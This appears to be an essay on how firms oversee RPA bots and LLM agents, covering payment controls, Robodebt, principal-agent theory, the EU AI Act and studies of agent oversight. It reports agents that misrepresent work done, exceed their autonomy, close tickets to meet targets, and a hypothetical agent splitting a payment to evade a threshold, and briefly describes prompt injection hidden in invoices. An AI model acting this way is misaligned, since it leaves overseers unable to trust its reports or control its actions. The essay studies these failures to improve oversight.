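O2 stopped doing some checks altogether. Its staff had been checking that each of hundreds of thousands of orders had gone out, although the process was 99.99% accurate. Dropping that check was reasonable, since a customer whose phone doesn't arrive will complain. It would be much riskier to drop a check on suppliers' bank details on the grounds that fraud is rare, since the firm may not find out about a fraud until the money has gone.

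These case studies probably make RPA look better than it was. Blue Prism, which sold the software all three firms used, sponsored the research. Lacity and Willcocks (2021) explain in *Becoming Strategic with Intelligent Automation* that they started with known successes and looked for failures later. They add that only 13% of organisations had scaled up their RPA by the end of 2019. The cases are therefore better evidence of how automation works when it succeeds than of how often it succeeds.

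### Where the difficult cases went

At Xchanging, a robot checked and created the documents that insurance brokers use to submit premiums. Employees first put the brokers' data into a standard template. The robot then completed the case or put it in an exception queue for people to handle.

By May 2015, Xchanging's robots were completing 93% of cases, against a target of 80%. Most of the rest were business exceptions, meaning cases the rules didn't cover, and few were technical faults. At the firm's reported volume of 70,000 cases a month, the remaining 7% would leave 4,900 cases a month for people to handle.

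Those cases also take longer. Lacity and Willcocks describe a company whose employees each processed 12 healthcare claims an hour before automation and about seven afterwards, because the robots now handled the easy ones. The company adjusted its targets and pay. If it had kept the old target, employees would have had five minutes for a difficult claim that needed more than eight.

The clerk could face the same problem if the invoice agent handles the routine invoices. She may have fewer cases and still need almost as much time. A manager who looks only at the number of cases could easily give her too little time.

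### Why scripts broke

An RPA script looks for each button in a location that someone has specified. At the energy company, someone had to reconfigure the script when another program added a button or menu item.

Scripts also lacked common sense. When O2 took advance orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered more than once. A person would probably have realised that each of them wanted one phone, but the robot shipped several. O2 had believed its rules were complete, but it had to add "common sense" rules that it had never needed when employees filled the gaps themselves.

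Other failures began with management. Lacity and Willcocks mention poor change management, and sabotage by employees after badly chosen personnel policies. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, which covers an interview study of RPA in accounting, lists five main problems, the first being that firms often use RPA as a quick fix for faults in their underlying systems.

An LLM agent should cope better with the technical problems. It can search for a button that has moved, and it would probably flag three identical phone orders. But when a script can't find its button, it often stops, and someone is likely to notice. An agent may instead find another way to finish the task, which may be wrong. Firms that replace scripts with agents may therefore see fewer breakdowns but more unnoticed mistakes.

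### Passwords, changes and logs

Because RPA was cheap and needed few developers, people outside the IT department could create bots faster than anyone tracked them. Auditors then had to ask who controlled the bots' passwords, who could change their scripts, and whether anyone read their activity logs.

By December 2022, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the federal government, had 119 active bots and had retired 24. The GSA Office of Inspector General's audit *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) found that the agency had sensible rules but didn't follow them. The employees who ran the bots were supposed to review activity logs every week, but the agency had never given them access to the logs. The agency also hadn't done the annual reviews it required for each bot.

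Within 14 days of retiring a bot, the agency was supposed to remove access for the people who had run it, but it missed that deadline for 55 of 56 people. For more than four months, two of them kept access to a bot that had handled Social Security numbers.

Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023 the agency dropped the weekly and annual reviews from its policy. Some of the requirements may have been excessive, but the agency didn't replace the reviews with an equally strong check. The audit shows that a written requirement for human review can exist for years without any review taking place, though it doesn't show that any bot caused serious damage.

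*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) is guidance from COSO, an American body whose internal control framework many firms use. It recommends that firms keep an accurate list of all bots that run unattended, formally approve and test every change, and keep logs detailed enough for an auditor to retrace what a bot did. It also recommends that firms prevent the person who writes a change from putting it into live use.

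All of this applies to the invoice agent, because none of it depends on how the software reaches its decisions. For example, if the agent uses the clerk's login, the log will show her name beside payments she never saw. The agent needs its own account, and someone has to close it when the firm stops using the agent.

### Four controls on payments

Accountants developed most controls on payments with people in mind. Four of them matter most here.

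Segregation of duties means nobody can complete a risky transaction alone. For instance, an employee who can edit suppliers' bank details can't also release payments. An approval threshold requires a second person to approve transactions above a certain amount. An exception queue holds cases that meet a stated condition until a person deals with them. Reconciliation compares two records that should agree, such as the firm's accounts and its bank statement.

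The table shows how these controls would deal with three problems the invoice agent might face.

| Problem | What can stop the payment | What may reveal it later |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster gets a supplier's bank account changed | Segregation of duties, if a second person confirms the change with the supplier | The real supplier's statement, which shows the invoice as unpaid |
| A supplier sends the same invoice twice | An exception queue for any invoice that exceeds what the firm still owes on the order | Reconciliation with the supplier's statement, which shows an overpayment |
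| Someone splits a €12,000 bill into three invoices of €4,000 to stay under a €5,000 limit | An approval threshold that applies to the order's total | A review of payments grouped by supplier |

The changed bank account is the hardest to catch. A €3,000 invoice falls below the threshold, and reconciling the books with the bank statement doesn't help either, because both show €3,000 going to the account on file.

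Segregation of duties works only if the second person has a separate source of information. Suppose the agent can propose a change to a supplier's bank details but only the clerk can make it. If she decides by reading the agent's summary of the fraudster's email, both have relied on the same forged message. She should phone the supplier on a number the firm had before the email arrived.

A firm might instead try to segregate duties by having one agent edit the bank details and another release the payments. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same email, text that fools one may well fool the other.

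An agent would probably recognise "INV-1047" and "INV 1047" as the same invoice, while a script that looks for identical invoice numbers would miss the duplicate. The firm still shouldn't rely on the agent to catch it. If the order was for €2,000 of goods and the firm has already paid €2,000, its payment system can hold any further payment on that order, whatever the invoice number.

The split bill gets past both a limit on single payments and the agent's daily limit of €30,000. Adding up all the invoices on one order catches it, unless someone has split the order too. The firm could add up everything it pays each supplier in a month, but regular suppliers would exceed the limit all the time, so this works better as an occasional review than as an automatic block.

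An agent might also split a payment itself. If it had to pay a €12,000 invoice on time and the system rejected the payment, it could try paying in three instalments. A script wouldn't do this unless someone had programmed it to. Firms designed thresholds to stop dishonest people, but if they use agents, the thresholds also have to stop software that is only trying to finish its task.

### Robodebt

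From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a partly automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the scheme compared these reports with yearly tax data averaged across the year.

Averaging works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight of her claim. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$400 (a simplified rule), the scheme calculates an overpayment of

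13 × (A$1,000 − A$400) × 0.5 = A$3,900

She owes nothing. The scheme started from correct figures, including a yearly income that matches the tax records exactly, but it wrongly assumed that she earned that income evenly across the year.

Before Robodebt, a government officer would look into such a discrepancy and could ask the employer for payslips, which would have shown when the student worked. Robodebt largely removed that step. The department left recipients to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't, the scheme could use the average to calculate a debt.

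Removing the officers also removed a limit on how fast errors could spread. An officer who wrongly averages someone's income harms that person, but the same mistake in a program affects everyone with uneven earnings. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notifications a week by late 2016. At that rate, a fault that takes a month to find affects more than 80,000 notifications.

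The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, which reported in July 2023. The Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and didn't comply with the law on calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). It also concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

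By then the government had settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* puts the number of people affected at 453,000 and cites the Commission's estimate that the scheme, which was meant to save money, had a net cost of A$565 million.

The program did what its designers intended, so better software wouldn't have prevented this, and a test of whether it averaged incomes correctly would have found nothing wrong. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way didn't comply with the law. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's observation that the rules, once coded, stayed in place until a person changed them. An employee checking individual cases could have spared some people a false debt, but only someone with authority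 over the scheme could have stopped the scheme itself.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that governments shouldn't always require a person to oversee such software. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. The requirement does harm because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, and officials can answer any criticism of the software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

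Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

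At the energy company, two employees ran 300 robots, so each was responsible for about 500,000 transactions a month. Someone working 160 hours a month would have just over a second for each. This wasn't a problem, because their job was to schedule the robots and watch for anomalies. But if a manager had described them as the human check on every transaction, they would have been answerable for errors they had no chance of catching.

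Green's and Elish's arguments are strong objections to nominal oversight, but they are weaker against giving a named person the time, information and power to refuse. That person can add evidence that the software doesn't have. An Australian officer who asked for payslips could see that a debt was false, and a clerk who phones a supplier can discover a fraud that no record inside the firm would reveal.

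The clerk may still get the blame if she misses a fraud. A firm can make that fairer by naming the manager who sets her caseload as responsible too. If she has to confirm 60 changes of bank details by phone in a day, at ten minutes a call, she needs ten hours. The manager then has to hire help or let changes wait. Otherwise the firm has no real check on bank details, even if its procedures require one.

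### What the EU will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

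These duties haven't started yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

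The Act partly answers Green's objection, because it requires that overseers be able to understand and stop the system. But it sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch or the time they must have for each case. Its requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is modest, because someone can know about the bias and still approve a dangerous action.

Article 14 also covers only high-risk AI. Paying suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the manufacturer's invoice agent would probably fall outside it. A European version of Robodebt might not be covered either. The list includes reclaiming benefits, but the Act's preamble says that its definition of AI shouldn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. An LLM agent doing the same job would count as AI, though the harm to the student would be the same.

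### Testing an agent that can change its route

Controls that don't depend on how the software reached its decision carry over to LLM agents. A payment system that blocks any payment above what the firm owes on an order works equally well against a careless clerk, a faulty script and an agent that has misread an email. The same is true of separate logins, logs that the agent can't edit, and a phone call to the supplier. These controls have to be outside the agent, because it might not follow a limit written into its instructions.

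Firms cannot safely test an AI agent once and then trust it. This was never entirely safe with scripts either, which is why Eulerich and colleagues recommend regular tests. But one successful test of a script is informative, because a script follows the same steps whenever it gets the same input and the programs around it stay the same. *Multi-Agent AI*, by Allmendinger, Bonenberger and colleagues, contrasts this with systems of agents that build their workflow as they go. An agent in Salerno and colleagues' study changed its route in this way after its user refused several requests.

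Suppose the invoice agent mishandles a certain kind of credit note 2% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them is 0.98ⁿ, so the firm needs about 150 tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If the error rate is one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000. Running that many tests may be practical for matching invoices, but the firm can't test for a kind of fraud that nobody has thought of yet.

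The agent can also change after the test. Holmström (2026) argues in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* that approving an agent once isn't enough, because its abilities are uneven and shift as people alter the models, instructions and data around it. He proposes a written "delegation contract" for each workflow that sets out what the agent may do, what evidence it needs before acting and when it must stop and ask. The firm would reapprove the contract after a new model, a revised instruction, a new connection to another program, or a change in how often employees override the agent.

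The proposal is conceptual, so nobody yet knows whether such contracts reduce errors. GSA's experience suggests that a busy firm might let the reviews lapse. The firm could make that less likely by having the system suspend the agent's authority to pay when a review is overdue. Invoices would then pile up until someone did the review.

A firm also has less to retest if it gives the agent a smaller part of the process. Lacity and Willcocks describe how IBM combined the two kinds of software to sort requests for technical support. A machine-learning model classified each email, a script sent it to the right team, and a person handled the ones the model classified with low confidence. The manufacturer could similarly have its agent read invoices and propose payments, while a fixed program checks each payment against the order and the limits before sending it. The agent could still misread an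 invoice, but every payment it proposed would have to pass the same checks.

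## Does an agent need to be overseen more like an employee than a tool?

Unlike a payment script, an LLM agent chooses its own steps and then reports on them, much as an employee does. For about half a century, economists have used principal-agent theory to study how to supervise people who know more about their work than their boss does. Parts of the theory fit LLM agents well, but the parts about rewards assume a delegate who wants to be paid.

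### Hidden information and hidden action

Agency theory concerns a principal who delegates work to an agent, called the "delegate" here to avoid confusion with LLM agents. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989) explains that problems arise when the two want different things and the principal can't easily verify what the delegate is doing.

The principal can't tell before the work starts whether the delegate has the necessary skills (hidden information), and can't see what the delegate does once it starts (hidden action). In Eisenhardt's example, a scientist might claim expertise that his employer can't assess. Once hired, he might spend company time on a project of his own without his managers noticing, because the research is so complex.

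The principal can pay for monitoring, such as budgets, reports and extra managers, or reward the delegate for results. Rewarding results brings their interests closer together, but results also depend on luck. A salesperson on commission earns less in a recession however hard she works, so an employer usually has to pay people extra to accept that risk.

Monitoring is easiest when the person delegating a task can specify the correct steps in advance. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, studied 54 shops and found that the type of pay salespeople received was strongly related to whether the steps of their job could be specified in advance. When neither the steps nor the results are easy to measure, firms can select and train people who share their goals.

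The manufacturer can use some of these remedies on its invoice agent. Testing it on last year's invoices is a form of screening, which Guggenberger and colleagues list as a remedy for hidden information. Comparing its payments with the bank statement is monitoring. But a long dispute with a supplier has no set steps and no clear measure of success, so the firm would have to rely on the agent sharing its goals. The developer trained the agent, and the firm can only choose between models without knowing exactly what that training achieved.

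### Formal and real authority

If the clerk has to approve every change to a supplier's bank details, she has the right to decide, which *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls formal authority. Real authority, by contrast, is effective control over the decision, and it depends on who has the information.

In their model, a principal and a delegate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the delegate with probability *e*. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the delegate finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because overruling him blindly could be much worse. If neither finds out, nothing happens. The delegate therefore in effect decides with probability

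(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the clerk knows enough to judge one in ten cases for herself, and the agent knows enough to make a proposal in nine out of ten. If one's knowledge is unrelated to the other's, the agent in effect decides with probability

(1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81

The clerk herself decides 10% of cases, and in the remaining 9% neither she nor the agent knows enough to act. Her name is on every decision, but the agent made 89% of them.

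A clerk who has only the agent's summary lacks the facts, however carefully she reads it. This differs from the inattention of the testers who approved Anthropic's planted commands, because they had the dangerous text in front of them. If a separate source of information let the clerk judge two cases in ten, the agent's share would fall from 81% to 72%.

She may have little reason to look for that information. Let *B* be the value of the best decision to the principal, and *α* the fraction of that value she gets on average from the delegate's favourite. Being informed herself is then worth

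*B* × (1 − *α* × *e*)

If the best decision is worth €100 and *α* is 0.8, being informed is worth €60 to the principal when the delegate is informed half the time, but only €28 when the delegate is informed 90% of the time. A more capable delegate therefore gains real authority both by knowing more and by giving the principal less reason to check.

Automatic approval makes sense in this model because even the delegate's less suitable proposals don't harm the principal. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that the result changes if some proposals would cause a loss. An uninformed principal can then withhold approval until the delegate provides information that rules those proposals out.

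Paying a fraudster is clearly such a proposal, so the clerk's formal authority is useful even when she knows less than the agent. She can refuse every change of bank details that arrives without what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which is evidence the recipient can verify. The agent's explanation of why an email looked genuine is soft information, which is only a suggestion, while a confirmation that the clerk gets by phoning the supplier herself is much closer to hard information.

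### Why leaving staff alone can pay off

According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate gains real authority when the boss is overloaded or a decision is urgent, among other conditions. Both conditions apply when a clerk oversees a fast agent alongside other work.

With employees, the loss of control has a benefit, because people put more effort into finding good projects when they expect the boss to overrule them less often. In the model, a firm even does best by giving managers more subordinates than they can supervise closely, because an overloaded manager can't stifle initiative.

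This argument against micromanagement doesn't apply to an LLM agent, which has no career to advance and doesn't get discouraged. Checking its work still takes time and delays payments, but the firm doesn't need to limit checks to keep the agent motivated.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model to do the principal's share of the investigating. The AI has no significant cost of effort, but the employee working alongside it does, so the employee's motivation is the one that matters. He makes more effort to inform himself if he has the final say than if the AI does.

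Suppose the AI finds the principal's best option 80% of the time, and that option is worth half as much to the employee as his own favourite. In a simple version of the model, the employee becomes informed with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6 if he has the final say, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the AI does. He tries less hard when the AI decides because his knowledge then affects the decision only if the AI has found nothing.

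The model assumes that the AI always recommends what the principal wants once it has the facts, which an overseer can't take for granted. But the point about effort is plausible. If a manager routinely reverses a clerk's refusals, the clerk will probably stop looking for reasons to refuse.

### What users report about agents

Hidden action would matter little if agents did what people asked and accurately reported what they had done. *Babysitting AI Agents* collected cases in which users felt that an agent had failed to do one or both. The researchers searched 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to help find 4,367 that described at least one such failure. They sorted the 6,623 reported instances in these posts into 23 categories and seven groups.

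| Group | Share of instances | Example from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Running without progress, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | An agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | An agent did something other than the plan its user had approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | An agent wrongly reported that it had updated all of 15 files |
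| Failing to respect the limits of its autonomy | 15.7% | An agent that was supposed to give advice started rewriting the text |
| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | An agent gave wrong answers with great confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | An agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Meeting a target without achieving its purpose | 1.9% | An agent marked support tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed it |

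Misrepresentation is the problem most like having an unreliable employee. It includes false accounts of what the agent did (10.3% of all instances), the files and systems it was working with, its own tools, and its references. The failures over autonomy are also familiar from offices. Most involved an agent doing too much, such as taking on work nobody had asked for or making a serious change without checking first. In a few (1.2% of all instances), agents asked for permission they didn't need.

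The failures in the largest group look more like machine faults than problems a manager would have with an employee. In one, an agent tried to stop working 294 times and couldn't. A time limit or a spending cap would end that sort of failure, and neither requires a theory of what the agent wants.

### Why shares of posts are not failure rates

These percentages are shares of the failures that people wrote about. Calculating how often agents misrepresent their work would also require the total number of tasks people gave them, including the uneventful ones that nobody posted about.

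The shares don't even show which failures are most common. Suppose agents get stuck 1,000 times and misreport their work 3,000 times. Users notice every stuck agent but only one misreport in ten, and they post about a tenth of what they notice. That produces 100 posts about stuck agents and 30 about misreporting, so 77% of the posts are about stuck agents although misreporting is three times as common.

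Something like this seems to have happened on Reddit. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. The ranking of categories on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many people in the survey had experienced them (a correlation of 0.03). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had encountered it, but it made up only 1.3% of the Reddit instances.

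Asking people to recall failures worked no better. Before the participants read any scenarios, the researchers asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. No one mentioned flattery. A firm that asks its overseers once a year what has gone wrong with an agent will probably get a similarly incomplete list.

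The participants also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between the two ratings across the 23 categories. Bypassing security controls had the highest average severity, 4.24 out of 5. The failures they thought hard to notice included this one, acting on something important without asking, and giving a false account of work done.

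These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Some may have judged a failure more serious because it sounded hard to notice. People who had experienced a failure found it less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. But people can't report experiencing a failure they never noticed, so the ratings don't measure how many failures people miss.

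### When the person giving the instructions cheats

Principal-agent theory usually concerns misconduct by the delegate. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines misconduct by the principal instead. In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

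| How the rolls were reported | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported them | 95% |
| The person gave the program a rule for each number | about 75% |
| The person chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| The person set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results. People cheated more when they could get the program to cheat without spelling out how. The lie is hard to miss for someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6", whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to write it out.

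The figure for the dial may exaggerate the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so anyone who chose the middle as a reasonable compromise counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported numbers, and when they relabelled the dial in terms of how far to prioritise profit. The stakes were at most 60 cents, so the experiments are better evidence that vague goals make cheating easier than they are of how many managers would cheat at work.

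People mostly give instructions to LLM agents in ordinary language. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions telling a human and a language model how to report the rolls. The participants said that about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask the model to cheat significantly more than they asked the human to.

Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who earned more if they complied. They also ran a version in which people reported income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, whereas the models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

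Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. A sentence explicitly forbidding false reports worked better than a general reminder about honesty, but a manager who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

Employees who refuse dishonest orders act as a check on their managers, although few firms would list this among their controls. An agent that complies more readily weakens that check. Suppose the finance director tells the invoice agent to "keep as much cash in the account as possible until the end of the quarter." The agent might query valid invoices to delay paying them. A clerk given the same instruction might ask whether the director wanted that, and he would have to answer. If the agent acts without asking, he can tell himself that he never requested false queries.

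The effect of vague goals carries over to agents when people can set a target without saying how to reach it, and being able to do this is a large part of an agent's appeal. An overseer who checks only the agent's actions would see each query as a separate mistake. She also needs to see the instructions, and the firm could require a second person to approve any change to the agent's goals. This is easier with software than with staff, because written instructions leave a record that spoken ones don't.

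### Where the comparison with employees fails

Hidden action, unreliable reports and the gap between formal and real authority are problems with LLM agents as well as employees, because in both cases the overseer sees less than whoever does the work. The usual remedy of rewarding good results does not carry over to LLM agents.

A firm can't motivate an AI agent with a bonus or the threat of dismissal. Developers use rewards in training, but that happens before the agent reaches the firm. The firm can give the agent a target, but targets can cause some of the same problems as badly designed bonuses, as with the agent that closed support tickets too early. Athey and colleagues note that giving an AI the right objective means defining what the principal wants and putting it into digital form. The firm can also put commercial pressure on the vendor, which has revenue and a reputation to lose,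 but that works far more slowly than a manager talking to an employee.

An agent without self-interest may need just as much checking as one with it. In principal-agent theory, a delegate who shares the principal's goals will do what the principal wants even when unmonitored. But an agent that isn't trying to cheat anyone can still misread an invoice or believe a fraudster. An overseer who looks for signs of bad intent may therefore miss most of what goes wrong.

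Copies of one model can also repeat the same error. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of forged invoices. If their misses are independent, only 1% of forgeries get past both. More generally, the share that gets past both is

*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0.8, as it might be for two copies of the same model, 8.2% of forgeries get past both. The second reviewer then catches fewer than one in five of the forgeries that the first one missed. A firm can estimate *r* by showing both reviewers the same set of planted forgeries.

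The effect on a large operation is less one-sided. Suppose 20 clerks each receive the same forged letter, and each has a 5% chance of accepting it as genuine. On average one clerk accepts it, but there is a 36% chance that none do and practically no chance that all do. If 20 copies of a model have the same 5% error rate but all react identically, there is a 95% chance that none accept the letter and a 5% chance that all do. If each mistake costs €3,000, the average loss is €3,000 in both cases, but the copies have a 5% chance of losing €60,000 at once. Real copies won't react quite identically, so their risk lies somewhere in between. Copies are also easier to correct after a mistake, because one corrected instruction can reach all of them the same day, while a manager has to teach 20 clerks one by one.

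Outsiders can influence an AI agent in a way that has no close equivalent among staff. Principal-agent theory describes two parties with their own goals, but prompt injection lets a third party give the agent orders by hiding them in text it reads. The nearest comparison is bribery, but a fraudster who tries to bribe a clerk needs money and risks being reported. He can hide an instruction in an invoice for free and send the same invoice to a thousand firms. Since the agent's motives aren't the problem, the firm has to restrict what the agent can do after it reads text from strangers.

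### Who is responsible for an "AI employee"

Treating an agent as an employee may also obscure which people are responsible for it. An employee who breaks the rules can explain herself, lose her job or be taken to court. When a firm says "the agent approved the payment," no one has taken responsibility, though it sounds as if someone has. The die-roll experiments suggest that some people would welcome this, since participants cheated more when they could lie through a program.

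By contrast, the law on actual employees makes a principal liable for harm the delegate causes, under the doctrine of vicarious liability. Aghion and Tirole describe the legal view that this should apply when the principal had the power to intervene and the delegate can't fully pay for the damage. An LLM agent can't pay for any of it, so on that reasoning the liability belongs entirely to people and firms.

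They also report that legal specialists in the 1990s increasingly thought liability should take account of real authority. On this view, a director who oversees a few activities should bear more liability than one who oversees many, because the first could realistically have known what was going on. By the same reasoning, a clerk who can judge only one case in ten for herself should bear little of the blame for the other nine, which is another reason to hold the manager who sets her caseload responsible too.

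The word "employee" may also encourage trust that the agent hasn't earned. After a clerk has handled small payments well for a year, her manager has good reason to give her larger ones, because she is still the same person and has a job to lose. The invoice agent has no job to lose, and its developer may replace the underlying model overnight. The new model would keep the old one's name, login, spending limit and reputation.

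## Which forms of oversight suit LLM agents?

Since a firm can't motivate an LLM agent with pay, it has to rely on limits and checks. The firm can apply them before the agent starts, while the agent works or after it finishes. The timing affects what an overseer can catch and how much attention she has to give.

### Four kinds of oversight work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, most of them daily, and found four kinds of oversight work.

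Developers set limits before giving the agent a task. Some kept a list of things it must never delete, or a file of standing instructions that they continued to improve. Others did not change the default settings.

The developers also planned with the agent by going through several drafts of a plan, writing a crucial piece of code themselves, or dividing the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone, because one had made an important technical decision, forgotten it hours later and decided differently in another part of the same project.

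Developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. They noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code. After each correction they also had to check everything again, in case the agent had changed something else.

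Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the answers fall into those stages. The interviews are good evidence that oversight begins before the agent starts work, but not of how common each kind of oversight is. They took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. That is probably why the developers saw little need to watch the agents work, and they may see more need with agents that work for hours.

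### When passing tests look like proof

The developers took shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's work. They treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, and they trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

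Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is fair because nobody can read everything an agent produces. But test results can replace reading the code only if the tests cover whatever might be wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a programming agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a mistake that made a test fail, and in two it contained a mistake that the tests missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

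Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet they had seldom relied on the tests alone.

| How far people got with a hidden mistake | Cases |
|---|---|
| Faced one | 71 |
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the mistake | 35 |
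| Recognised the mistake | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The biggest loss came from checks that were too general. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a person has to think of refunds as a possible source of error.

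Knowledge of the programming language helped people fix the hidden mistakes. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the true difference could be much smaller. People also improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Some of this improvement may come from practice, but it suggests that overseers benefit from learning what they missed.

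### Do experienced users supervise better?

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

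Anthropic interprets this as supervision becoming better targeted. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent work on its own intervenes when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which requires some idea of what the agent is doing. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

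The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. People may stop reading individual actions and interrupt mainly when the agent annoys them. In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without examining the work. The staff's results could be due to better models as easily as to better supervision. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

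Both changes could also have other causes. Anthropic points out that Claude Code made new users approve each action by default, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The most experienced users may also always have been more willing to let an agent run. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use.

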